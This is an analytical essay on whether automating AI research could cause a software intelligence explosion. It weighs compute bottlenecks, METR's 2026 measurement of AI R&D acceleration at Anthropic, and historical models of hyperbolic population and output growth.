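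In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson calculates that with a mild compute bottleneck (σ of about 0.83), an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would make software progress at most about 30 times as fast. That rules out a singularity in the strict sense, but each year would still bring thirty years' worth of progress for as long as that pace lasted. Davidson also quotes Epoch AI acknowledging that it knew of no good estimate of how strongly experiments and insight complement each other in AI research.

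Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made a first attempt to estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between computing power and labor. They collected figures on staff, wages, computing power and its price for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, giving 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages during those years. If the companies responded by using far more of it per employee, σ should be high.

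Two versions of the analysis give different values for σ, which measures how easily labour and computing power can replace each other. The raw-computing version treats staff and computing power as the inputs to research and gives a σ of 2.58, at which each easily replaces the other. The frontier-experiments version instead measures computing power by the number of training runs it could support at the size of the company's largest, and gives a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

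The versions give different results because the price of a calculation fell while the price of a frontier-sized experiment rose. In both versions, the companies spent a growing share of their research money on computing. That suggests computing can replace other research inputs if its price fell, but that the companies can't do without it if its price rose.

If σ is above 1, Whitfill and Wu's model needs only the usual condition on r for an explosion. If σ is below 1, a fixed supply of experiments limits research effort, and progress can accelerate only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. In that case, a constant number of human researchers would eventually have caused an explosion too. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible. In the frontier-experiments version, more efficient algorithms don't remove the limit, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments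 and for frontier runs by the same factor.

| Data used | σ, raw computing | σ, frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Local wage levels used to correct for bias | 2.77 | 0.13 |
| Computing prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar in every check, but in the last row the estimate for raw computing falls on the other side of 1. The estimate for frontier experiments is steadier, but this is weak evidence that it is right, because the companies don't publish how much computing power goes to research. Whitfill and Wu relied on one press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and every year. The number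 of frontier experiments each company could run is therefore constant by assumption. They concede that this estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed much. The staff figures also include people who do no research, and many of the wages come from job postings and salary websites.

With such data, neither number deserves much weight. The study is more useful for showing that the dispute is about whether researchers can learn what they need from small models. If they can, raw computing is the right measure and a fixed stock of chips is only a mild constraint. That constraint could be decisive if experiments have to grow along with frontier models.

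### Do small experiments predict large models?

Some evidence suggests that the important discoveries require large-scale computing. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports that the algorithmic improvements that help large models most tend to take the most computing power to find and validate. A study by Gundlach and colleagues, one of Tadepalli's sources, attributes most of the progress in language-model training between 2012 and 2023 to changes whose benefit grows with the size of the model. Of the almost 7,000-fold gain it accounts for, only about 2.6-fold is independent of scale. If only the scale-independent part continued once the supply of chips stopped growing, efficiency would rise by about 9% a year, far too slowly for an explosion. This reading is pessimistic, because models would stay at their present large size and could still benefit from new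 ideas that work well at that size.

Chan and colleagues also point to evidence that small experiments can be informative. Researchers fit formulas called scaling laws to small training runs to predict how well much larger ones will do, and further research could plausibly improve these predictions. Computing power per employee also rose enormously in the four competing companies that Whitfill and Wu studied. This is some evidence that raw computing and labour are not strong complements. If they were, most of the extra computing would have been wasted, and it seems unlikely that the companies would have kept buying it.

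Ho and Whitfill (2025) argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that researchers have learned about as much as they can from historical data. They propose giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much they discover. If those with small budgets did nearly as well as those with large ones, computing power would look like a weak constraint. A second set of trials would test whether algorithms that succeed in small training runs also succeed in large ones. A third would vary algorithms and training data separately to find out how much apparent software progress comes from better data.

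These experiments would answer the question more directly than company accounts can, but they have limits that Ho and Whitfill acknowledge. Testing an algorithm at the frontier takes a frontier training run, which only a few companies can afford. A trial with human researchers also may not show what a million AI researchers would do with the same chips. One reader of the post would rather study what prevents AI from doing each task. Such work would provide evidence about α, complementing the budget trials' evidence about σ.

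Even the intermediate assumption that σ is exactly 1 makes a large difference. A lack of extra computing power then slows progress without setting a ceiling, and the relevant returns are r multiplied by labour's share of research costs. Ho and Whitfill put that share at about a third, which brings all their estimates of r below 1, including the one for language models, which falls from 1.89 to 0.63. With a fixed stock of chips, an explosion therefore requires either σ above 1, meaning that labour replaces computing power more easily, or r above 3.

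### Training runs and chip factories

Some steps take time no matter how much labour or computing power is available. According to Chan and colleagues, the most significant is the training run, which can take three months or more for a leading model. If every new generation needed a run of that length, at most four could be trained one after another in a year. The generation-time theorem would then rule out a singularity in the strict sense, although four large steps a year could still transform the field.

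Developers could avoid some of the wait by repeatedly improving an existing model after its main training, or by making training itself more efficient. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson argue that algorithmic improvements have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past, so further improvements could gradually shorten them and let progress keep accelerating.

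A company can use a gain in training efficiency to train a better model or to shorten the training run, but it can't get the full benefit of both. If efficiency rises fourfold, the company can train a model as good as the last one in about three weeks instead of three months, train a model with four times the effective compute in the usual three months, or choose something in between. So far, competition has mostly favoured better models over shorter runs. A loop in which every round must produce a better model in less time needs larger efficiency gains than one in which each round must achieve only one of these. Improving an existing model avoids this choice, but Chan and colleagues don't know how far it can go.

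Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that limits on how much research can happen in parallel also slow progress. In a model that Ho and Whitfill attribute to Philip Trammell, the current quality of software and the amount of research effort complement each other. A sudden increase in researchers then achieves only as much as existing software allows until that software improves. This limit has the most effect at the start of an explosion, when the workforce would grow fastest.

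New chips take longest, because building the factories and data centres for better hardware usually takes years. AI already helps to design chips, and Chan and colleagues suggest that it could speed up robotics and eventually automate chip production. Until then, more hardware would arrive too slowly to help a software loop that takes months.

### Data and slow feedback

AI companies have relied heavily on text from the internet, but the supply grows slowly. Chan and colleagues cite one projection that it will be too small to support even the current pace of progress after 2028. Examples written by human experts may not help much either once AI systems surpass the experts.

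The main way round a shortage of training data is to let models produce their own. A model attempts a problem in mathematics or programming many times, a program checks the answers, and training reinforces whatever worked. This has driven much of the recent progress in those fields. It should also work for parts of AI research, since an AI agent can change training code, run it and see whether the result improves. Cunningham and colleagues also mention research finding that most algorithmic progress has allowed models to get more out of the same data. If so, a shortage need not become a bottleneck.

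In biology and other fields that depend on the physical world, checking an answer can take months, and the result may still be ambiguous. Testing a drug designed by AI means waiting for cells to grow and patients to respond. An explosion in capabilities might therefore be limited to fields where feedback is quick. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimising AI code and scoring well on research benchmarks, from the broad ones that most economically valuable work requires. The narrow ones could start improving much faster while the broad ones improve at their old pace.

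They note that the acceleration could stall within AI research for a similar reason. AI systems might become extremely good at improving anything with a clear numerical target but remain mediocre at the kinds of algorithmic research that lack one. The acceleration would then slow as the measurable improvements ran out.

### Automation that outruns the bottleneck

Believers in an explosion have a good general reply to the argument from human tasks. Those tasks put a low ceiling on research only if the automated share stays fixed, and that share is rising. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) of 0.5, increasing the automated share from 90% to 99% raises the ceiling from 100-fold to 10,000-fold. If automation continues quickly enough, research never reaches the ceiling.

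*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research sectors that contribute to one another's progress. Better software helps chip research, better chips help software research, and higher output pays for more of both. Bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth in this model if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research plus 5% automation elsewhere leads to a singularity within six years.

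The result matters because it shows that complementary tasks alone don't settle whether an explosion is possible, but it depends on conditions that may not hold. The loop in this model includes chips and the wider economy, so the result doesn't show that software could explode on a fixed stock of chips. The simulation starts from complete automation of software research, which believers in weak links doubt. The automated share also has to keep approaching 100%. If it stopped at 99%, the ceiling would stop rising, although a 10,000-fold increase in research effort would still be dramatic. Chan and colleagues, who see the result as support for the possibility of an explosion, say that nobody has data on which tasks will prove hard to automate or how much they would hold back the rest.

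The ceiling formula also assumes that the whole human staff can move to whatever tasks remain and do proportionally more of them. When AI does 99.9% of the work, a company's thousand researchers all move to work that used to occupy one of them. A thousand people may be able to review a thousand times as many results as one person, but they probably can't choose the company's research strategy a thousand times as fast. If the extra people didn't speed up the remaining task at all, the ceiling would be 1,000-fold instead of a million-fold with σ at 0.5, and there would be no gain with σ at 0.

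Automating more tasks also doesn't relieve a shortage of experiments, but making each experiment more informative could. In the frontier-experiments version of Whitfill and Wu's model, a researcher who can extrapolate from runs a thousandth the size of a frontier run can run a thousand times as many useful experiments with the same compute. If that ability stays constant, it doesn't affect whether an explosion happens, because the number of experiments is still fixed. But if better AI systems could draw the same conclusions from ever smaller runs, the number would grow without any new chips.

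## Whether AI is already speeding up its own development

AI companies now use AI throughout their own research, so people can begin to measure the feedback loop instead of only modelling it. The most obvious measurement is how much faster research goes with AI's help, but that doesn't show whether the loop can sustain itself. Research could double in pace once and then stop accelerating, or even slow down again as ideas get harder to find.

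In the table below, a company takes 12 months to make the progress that used to take it 24. The columns differ in what happens to the pace each time the company makes that much progress again.

| Blocks completed | Pace falls 20% after each block | Pace stays the same | Pace rises 25% after each block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | month 12 | month 12 | month 12 |
| 2 | 27 | 24 | 21.6 |
| 3 | 46 | 36 | 29.3 |
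| 5 | 98 | 60 | 40.3 |
| 10 | 399 | 120 | 53.6 |
| Infinitely many | never | never | 60 |

After the first year, all three records are identical. Several years of faster and faster progress would not prove much either, because companies also hire more people and buy more chips. The loop sustains itself only if the pace would hold steady or rise after companies stopped adding people and chips.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

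From 12 August to 29 October 2026, staff of METR, the group behind the time-horizon measurements, studied research at Anthropic. They saw unreleased models' scores, internal surveys, and figures on training compute and spending on AI agents, and interviewed about 15 employees. They published their findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

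METR measured progress with Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score per model. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic now improves its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

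METR had compute figures for many areas of training and was confident that faster growth in training compute, another possible cause, did not produce the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's guess that the use of AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. METR considers that number very uncertain and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025.

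The 1.9 may understate AI's effect on software progress, because training compute could still have been growing at its old rate. Suppose half of Anthropic's earlier progress came from more compute and half from better software, close to Tadepalli's split for the time horizon. If the compute half continued as before, software progress must have become 2.8 times as fast to bring the total to 1.9. If AI caused 80% of the additional progress, it roughly doubled the pace of software progress. However, this doesn't show what software could achieve on a fixed stock of chips.

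The acceleration might also come partly from companies spending a larger share of their compute on reinforcement learning. While that share is small, a company can increase it much faster than its total compute. *METR Time Horizons*, an online analysis, estimates that the time horizon now grows about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute spending. METR had data on reinforcement learning and could look for this shift, but outsiders can't check for it themselves.

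Readers can't check most of the other evidence either. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the details could help other developers go faster. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* also notes disagreement within METR's team. METR takes no payment for its assessments, which is some reason to trust its judgement, but readers have to rely on that judgement more than is ideal.

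METR gives two reasons why 1.9 could be too high. Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later acceleration. If a normal pace for those years was 25% higher, for instance, the acceleration would be about 1.5-fold. The index also concentrates on tasks that are easy to check, and progress on messier work may have sped up less. In an earlier experiment that METR's *Notes* summarises, software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written code changes that had passed a benchmark's automatic tests. But METR could also have underestimated the acceleration, since automating more research tasks may speed up progress further.

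Anthropic's own estimates were similar. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, recounts that in August the company said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version, the company put its central estimate just below 2 and said this was more likely too high than too low, though the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty, but crossing a threshold has consequences under Anthropic's policies. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low but thought those models had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold.

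In a response reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions make them harder to check. He promised the company's own analysis of its speed within weeks, and wrote that it is hard to say exactly how much AI speeds up the research.

### Why public models show a steadier pace

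The best public models show no comparable jump since October 2025. In Epoch AI's data to September 2026, the highest ECI score rose by about 14 points a year from September 2024. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and its GPT-6 Astra scored 167 thirteen months later, a rate of about 16 points a year. If the pace had doubled in October 2025, the gain between those two models would have been closer to 30 points.

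In April 2026, Epoch AI compared straight-line and hyperbolic fits on four measures of capability, including the ECI and METR's time horizon. It found a clear acceleration in several measures around the 2024 release of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. AI did little AI research at the time, so a new training method is the more likely cause. That would make it a one-off speed-up, which would appear on a chart as a straight line that turns steeper at one date.

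A hyperbola would instead suggest that progress keeps raising its own pace, but the two are hard to distinguish with only a few years of data. If the ECI gained 15 points in one year and its pace then rose by 10%, it would be only 1.5 points higher after two years than if the pace had stayed constant. Gradual acceleration is therefore easy to miss in public data, though a sudden doubling of the pace is not. Epoch AI adds that progress may have sped up less on tasks whose answers are hard to verify than on its four measures.

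Anthropic's internal results can differ from the public record partly because they include newer models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased models that finished training between July and October 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone could show an unchanged trend with one jump, at Anthropic's Mythos model, but he argues that the internal models rule this out. The estimated acceleration was at least 1.5-fold in the technical document for Anthropic's Opus 5.5, 1.7-fold in the one for Haiku 5.5, and 1.9-fold once METR added the newest models. These increases may only reflect more data about the same year rather than a rising pace, and METR's confidence interval covers all three figures.

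The two indexes also test somewhat different skills. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd found no clear explanation for the difference, but his best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and more tasks that require a model to act on its own, while progress at the top of Epoch's comes more from mathematics. Todd would watch Anthropic's index because coding skill matters more for a feedback loop. That is a good reason, but the index could rise quickly while other abilities did not. In addition, Epoch's frontier uses the best public model from any company, so a single company that is catching up can improve faster than the frontier for a while.

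If Anthropic's acceleration is real and extends beyond the tasks in its own index, the public scores of its models should start to climb faster as it releases new ones. A constant delay between training and release would make the faster climb appear later but would not flatten it. If the scores don't climb faster, the most likely explanations are that delays before release have grown or that the internal index exaggerates general progress.

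### From lines of code to research progress

The companies often report more dramatic figures on automation than METR does. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that its AI agents run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents. By its count, Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. In September, Anthropic estimated, using ratings made by its own models, that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

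Neither share converts directly into a speed-up. Suppose programming took up 40% of a researcher's week and AI removed four-fifths of it. That would save 32% of the week, so the researcher could do at most 1.47 times as much research if nothing else got faster. The figure for work that Claude leads is 26%. If AI did that share of all research tasks with no human effort, the ceiling formula from the discussion of bottlenecks implies that research effort would be multiplied by at most 1.35 when tasks can't replace one another (σ = 0) and at most 1.83 when σ is 0.5. Supervision takes time, so the actual gain from those tasks would be smaller.

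These shares are also a poor guide to when research will be fully automated. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Six months of data is a weak basis for this projection, because the quarter of research automated so far was probably the easiest.

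Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, tried to infer how much AI is speeding up its own development from the amount of code written. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026) argues that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone have therefore more than doubled what each researcher achieves, though other METR staff disagree. His argument assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old.

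The simplest version of such a model sets the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work at 1. Research output then rises by a factor of 8^s, where s is the share of their time that researchers spend coding. Output rises 1.5-fold if s is one-fifth, doubles if it is one-third, and rises 2.8-fold if it is one-half.

People replying to Kwa objected that other work may be the bottleneck. One reader described testing more product ideas than before but finding good ones about as often. Someone who spent half the week on other work could at most double that work by giving up coding. If research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, they would have no use for more than twice as much code as before. An eightfold rise in code means either that other work isn't a strict bottleneck or that much of the new code is worth little. Anthropic itself believes that at least some of it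 is worth less, and The Decoder quotes the company as calling the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

Staff estimates are even larger. In a March 2026 survey of 130 Anthropic employees, the median respondent thought Claude Mythos Preview had raised output fourfold. By October, staff who used the strongest internal model put their productivity at around 12 times what it would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little effort in informal polls and a gain for one person is not the same gain for the company. If everyone's effort had risen twelvefold and the pace of software progress had only doubled, then λ, which measures how much additional research effort helps at a given moment, would be about 0.28, lower than the 0.39 Erdil and colleagues found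 for chess. A value this low is possible, but exaggerated self-reports are a simpler explanation.

People can misjudge how much AI helps them, even on their own tasks. METR's (2026) survey of AI use cites an early-2025 experiment in which participants overestimated AI's effect on the time their tasks took by an average of 40 percentage points. In the survey itself, 349 technical workers reported a median 1.4-fold to 2-fold change in the value of their work (METR, *Featured Research*).

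Surveys tend to exaggerate the gain from AI, but controlled experiments can understate it, because people who benefit greatly from AI don't want to work without it. In an update on a later experiment, METR (2026) found a change of only about 4% among newly recruited open-source developers, with a confidence interval that included zero. But the experiment missed some developers and tasks for which the gains could be much higher.

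At the start of 2026, estimates from people close to the field were far below the fourfold and twelvefold gains that Anthropic's staff reported. *My picture of the present in AI*, written before the Mythos announcement, puts the speed-up of research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at 1.4-fold in January and 1.6-fold a few months later. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in a February podcast that coding models gave a total speed-up of perhaps 15–20%, up from 5% six months earlier. If these numbers and METR's are all roughly right, most of AI's contribution arrived within a year.

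### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

Two analyses from before METR's report concluded that the feedback from AI to AI research was too weak to sustain an acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues, writing in July 2026, also found that it was getting stronger. In September, the writer and investor Ramez Naam calculated in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. For example, if every 10% improvement in AI made the next one 10% harder to achieve but made researchers only 1–2% more productive, AI would offset only a tenth to a fifth of the added difficulty, and more people and chips would have to make up the rest.

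METR's figures allow a rough check. In Tadepalli's baseline, staff at the leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold a year while software efficiency improved at a roughly constant rate, so each year of progress at the old pace took 2.4 times as much research effort as the one before. If Anthropic now makes 2.8 such years of software progress in a year, research effort has to rise about twelvefold, or 3.5 doublings, to hold the pace. AI's contribution doubled the pace over the same year. If doubling the effort doubles the pace (λ = 1), AI has supplied about one of the 3.5 doublings. If parallel research is as inefficient as it is in chess (λ = 0.4), doubling the pace is worth about 2.6 doublings of effort, so AI has supplied most of the 3.5.

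The table repeats the calculation across the range that METR would not find surprising. It keeps the assumptions that half of the old progress came from compute, that AI caused 80% of the acceleration, and that AI contributed very little at the start of the year.

| Total pace compared with before | Pace of software progress | Part of that due to AI | How much stronger the loop must be, λ = 1 | Same, λ = 0.4 |
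|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.6-fold | 1.4-fold | 3.9 times | 1.6 times |
| 1.9 | 2.8-fold | 2.1-fold | 3.4 times | 1.4 times |
| 3 | 5-fold | 2.8-fold | 4.3 times | 1.7 times |

The answer barely depends on how large the acceleration was, because a faster pace means a larger contribution from AI but also uses up ideas faster. On these assumptions, the loop falls short in every row, so METR's result doesn't overturn the conclusion of Cunningham and colleagues. That result does make Naam's figure look too pessimistic.

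The staff figures matter much more. If academics and other engineers contributed to past progress and the whole group grew by only 50% a year, holding the pace takes far less additional effort. In the middle row, the loop would then need to be only 1.6 times stronger if λ is 1, and would already be strong enough if λ is 0.4. Uncertainty about these figures is also what makes r so hard to estimate, and measuring Anthropic's pace more precisely would not remove it. The calculation also leaves out the growing supply of compute for experiments, so the true shortfall is larger if that supply drove much of the past progress.

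METR looked for obstacles that might slow Anthropic down and, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, reported no evidence of significant limits from algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data in the next 12 months. METR had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it got more detailed information, and it isn't confident in this assessment. If the finding is correct, it makes another year of rapid progress more likely. But Anthropic can keep adding chips, so the finding is weak evidence about whether software could keep accelerating without more chips.

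The loop could also get stronger as AI takes over more of the work. AI now speeds up Anthropic's research mainly by assisting people. METR concluded, as McCandlish summarises it, that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. But the tasks that still need humans limit research effort, and that limit rises faster as fewer of them remain, so later steps in automation can add more than earlier ones. In its May review of an earlier risk report, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before AI fully automates it.

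## Past acceleration in population and output

Records from AI companies cover only a few years, too short a time to show whether a feedback loop lasts, but world population provides a much longer record. Over thousands of years, larger populations produced more inventions, which supported even larger populations. Growth sped up so much that several researchers fitted curves to it that reach infinity within a few decades of the present. The best-known date for reaching infinity, November 2026, has passed.

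### The doomsday equation

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) calculated in *Doomsday* that human population would become infinite on 13 November 2026 if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. They reasoned that because people can communicate and work together against nature, a larger population might live better and grow at a higher percentage rate than a smaller one. Other animals, such as fruit flies in a milk bottle, compete for food and multiply more slowly as the bottle fills up.

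To test this, they collected 24 estimates of world population since the time of Christ and fitted the formula

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. This is hyperbolic growth with a growth exponent p of about 2. Each doubling takes about half the time left before the asymptote. The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%, and the date had a margin of 5.5 years either way. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, notes that the choice of day was a joke, because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

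Mathematicians and demographers wrote to the journal to call the work "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd". But textbooks kept citing the equation into the 1980s, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), and for about three decades it predicted population better than most experts did. *Doomsday Friday* (Pielke, 2026) compares the equation with the UN's estimate for 2026, which is about 8.3 billion.

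| Date | Population by the formula | Actual population | Yearly growth by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3 billion | 1.5% |
| 1987 | 4.7 billion | 5 billion | 2.5% |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.8 billion | 14% |
| 13 November 2026 | infinite | 8.3 billion | infinite |

Actual growth had slowed to about 1% a year by 2020 and is probably slightly lower now.

World population stayed roughly in line with von Foerster's forecast for about thirty years after its growth rate stopped rising, so anyone who checked only the number of people would have thought the theory still held. UA.News' *Von Foerster's 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026) reports that the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen dates the peak in the growth rate to the early 1960s, just after von Foerster's paper appeared. Population still grew by an average of 1.9% a year between 1960 and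 1987, which was faster than the formula required until the mid-1970s. The resulting lead kept population close to the forecast until about 1993.

### How falling birth rates cut the loop

The economist Michael Kremer proposed a mechanism for the curve in 1993. In his model, more people have more ideas, so technology improves at a percentage rate proportional to population. Better technology produces more food. Under the conditions Thomas Malthus described, people then raise more children until income per person returns to its earlier level. Population therefore grows in step with technology, at a percentage rate proportional to its own size, so the growth exponent is again 2.

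Kremer tested this on population estimates reaching back a million years. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, a study for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Roodman (2020) reports that Kremer estimated p at 2.22, with a standard error of 0.11. Kremer also had evidence that did not depend on fitting a curve. Rising seas separated the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from the Old World at the end of the last ice age, and the regions that started with more people had more advanced technology when Europeans reconnected them. The sample is small, but it supports the idea that more people produce more inventions.

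The other half of the loop broke because people stopped having more children as their incomes rose. Roodman cites UN figures of almost five births per woman in the early 1950s and about 2.5 in the late 2010s. The figure is now about 2.2, according to Kurier's *Weltbevölkerung* (2026). Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick estimate that in 2026 world fertility probably fell below replacement level for the first time in history. They project that the population will peak at about 9 billion by 2056, according to APN's *Рождаемость в мире впервые упала ниже уровня воспроизводства населения* (2026), while the UN projects a peak of 10.3 billion in the 2080s.

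One explanation, which Roodman takes from the economist Oded Galor, is that better technology made education more valuable, so parents had fewer children and invested more in each. If this is right, the technological progress that had allowed parents to feed more children later led them to have fewer, which ended the loop.

Von Foerster and colleagues argued that technology had kept up with population for a hundred generations and would do so for at least three more. They expected people to be "squeezed to death" rather than to starve, and they proposed a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would halve the birth rate. They were right that food would not be the limit. The birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, mostly because families chose to have fewer children. No one could have predicted this from the two thousand years of data, which included almost no societies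 that were rich by modern standards.

A real feedback loop can therefore fit the data for centuries and then end because one link changes, even when no physical limit is near. Some economists think AI workers could restore the loop, since a richer economy can build more of them. A loop in AI research could end the same way if, for example, better models stopped making their developers' experiments more productive, and the change might not appear in a chart of overall progress for years.

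### Hanson's growth modes

Economic output kept growing rapidly after population growth slowed, so the historical argument now relies mainly on output. The economist Robin Hanson argued in 2000 that world output over two million years looks like a sequence of exponential growth modes. In his estimates, output doubled about every 224,000 years under hunting, every 909 years under farming and every 6.3 years under industry. Roodman explains that in this model all the modes exist from the beginning, but the faster ones start out too small to see and take a very long time to overtake the slower ones.

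World output grew about 250 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and about 140 times as fast under industry as under farming. If another mode followed with a similar ratio, output would double every nine to sixteen days, based on Hanson's estimate of 6.3 years for the pure industrial mode. Actual output took about 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019, and starting from that pace gives a doubling time of four to seven weeks. Either would be a qualitative break, but both figures are extrapolated from only two transitions.

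No single mode leads to a singularity in the strict sense, but an endless series could if the modes shortened quickly enough.

### Roodman's hyperbola with shocks

Roodman fitted one hyperbola to world output since 10,000 BCE but added random shocks at every moment, to allow for events such as an epidemic that delays an invention. His estimate of p is 1.55, with a standard error of 0.05. In his model, the median date for infinite output is 2047, and the probability that output never becomes infinite is about 10^−69.

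Other researchers found similar curves. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) describes output from the year 1 to 1973 with a hyperbola that corresponds to a p of 1.5. Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, date the asymptote for both population and output to 2052, give or take ten years. They expect a transition to new behaviour around then, rather than literally infinite population or output. Such studies draw on many of the same historical reconstructions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their data were independent.

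The probability of 10^−69 is only as reliable as the model, and Roodman does not take the infinity literally. He reports that most of the historical figures fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's predictions. If the model's shocks were the right size, only about a fifth would fall there. So the historical series is smoother than the model implies, perhaps because scholars filled the gaps between scarce early estimates with smooth curves.

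Recent growth is also too slow for an asymptote in 2047. On a smooth hyperbola, the time left before the asymptote is 1/[(p − 1)g], where g is the current growth rate. With Roodman's exponent and a 2047 asymptote, output should have been growing by almost 7% a year in 2020. It had grown by an average of about 3.7% a year since 2000, which would put the asymptote about 50 years away. If growth stays at 3.7%, the same calculation in 2040 will still put it about 50 years away.

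Roodman thinks the steadiness of modern growth needs explaining at least as much as the earlier acceleration. US income per person has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820, but standard models produce constant growth only if some input is assumed to grow at a constant rate. If output feeds back into every input, including population and technology, the economy typically takes off or declines. In one pair of simulations, Roodman set the initial levels of technology and capital to 0.03107 in one economy and 0.03117 in the other. The first economy fell into permanent poverty, while the second grew explosively after a long period of near-stagnation.

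In the same example, the growing difficulty of finding ideas would by itself make a stagnant economy stable only if β, which measures how quickly that difficulty grows, were at least 10. Roodman's recalculation of the US data gives a β of about 4. This is a good answer to the claim that diminishing returns make a takeoff impossible. But his example still assumes that, apart from a mild drag from technology, higher output raises population growth, and that relationship stopped holding in the 20th century.

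### Rough data and a few large steps

Nobody counted the world's population in ancient times. For the year 1, the doomsday formula gives about 95 million people, while Johansen and Sornette use an estimate of about 300 million. Figures for ancient output are even less certain because they also require a guess about how well people lived.

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), the researcher Ben Garfinkel argued that historical data on population and output cannot show that growth accelerated smoothly along a hyperbola rather than in a few large steps. The record would look much the same if growth had been roughly constant for long periods and jumped with the arrival of farming and then of industry. A hyperbola implies that growth should already be speeding up again, whereas a pattern of separate steps doesn't indicate when the next one will come.

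Yakovenko's analysis of current population data supports Garfinkel on this point. Population grew exponentially until about 3000 BCE, accelerated slowly until about 1700, and then followed a much steeper hyperbola until about 2000. The number of people added each year roughly quadrupled around 1700, which he attributes to the start of the Industrial Revolution and the use of fossil fuels. The curve that fits the data before 1700 reaches infinity in 3130, and the later one in 2030. Von Foerster and colleagues claimed that Elizabeth I could have predicted doomsday to within 110 years, but with Yakovenko's data she would have been wrong by more than 1,000 years.

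A population curve that stays finite can also forecast poorly. Yakovenko used one to predict that population will peak at 8.23 billion in 2030 and fall to 5.8 billion by 2062. The UN's estimate for 2026 is already above that peak, although he used World Bank figures, which are slightly lower.

### Charts of milestones

Kurzweil's best-known charts track major events, from the origin of life to the personal computer, rather than population or output. They plot the time between each event and the next against how long ago the event happened. On logarithmic scales, the points lie close to a straight line, with the gaps getting shorter towards the present. Kurzweil combined 15 lists of events to reduce the influence of any one author's choices.

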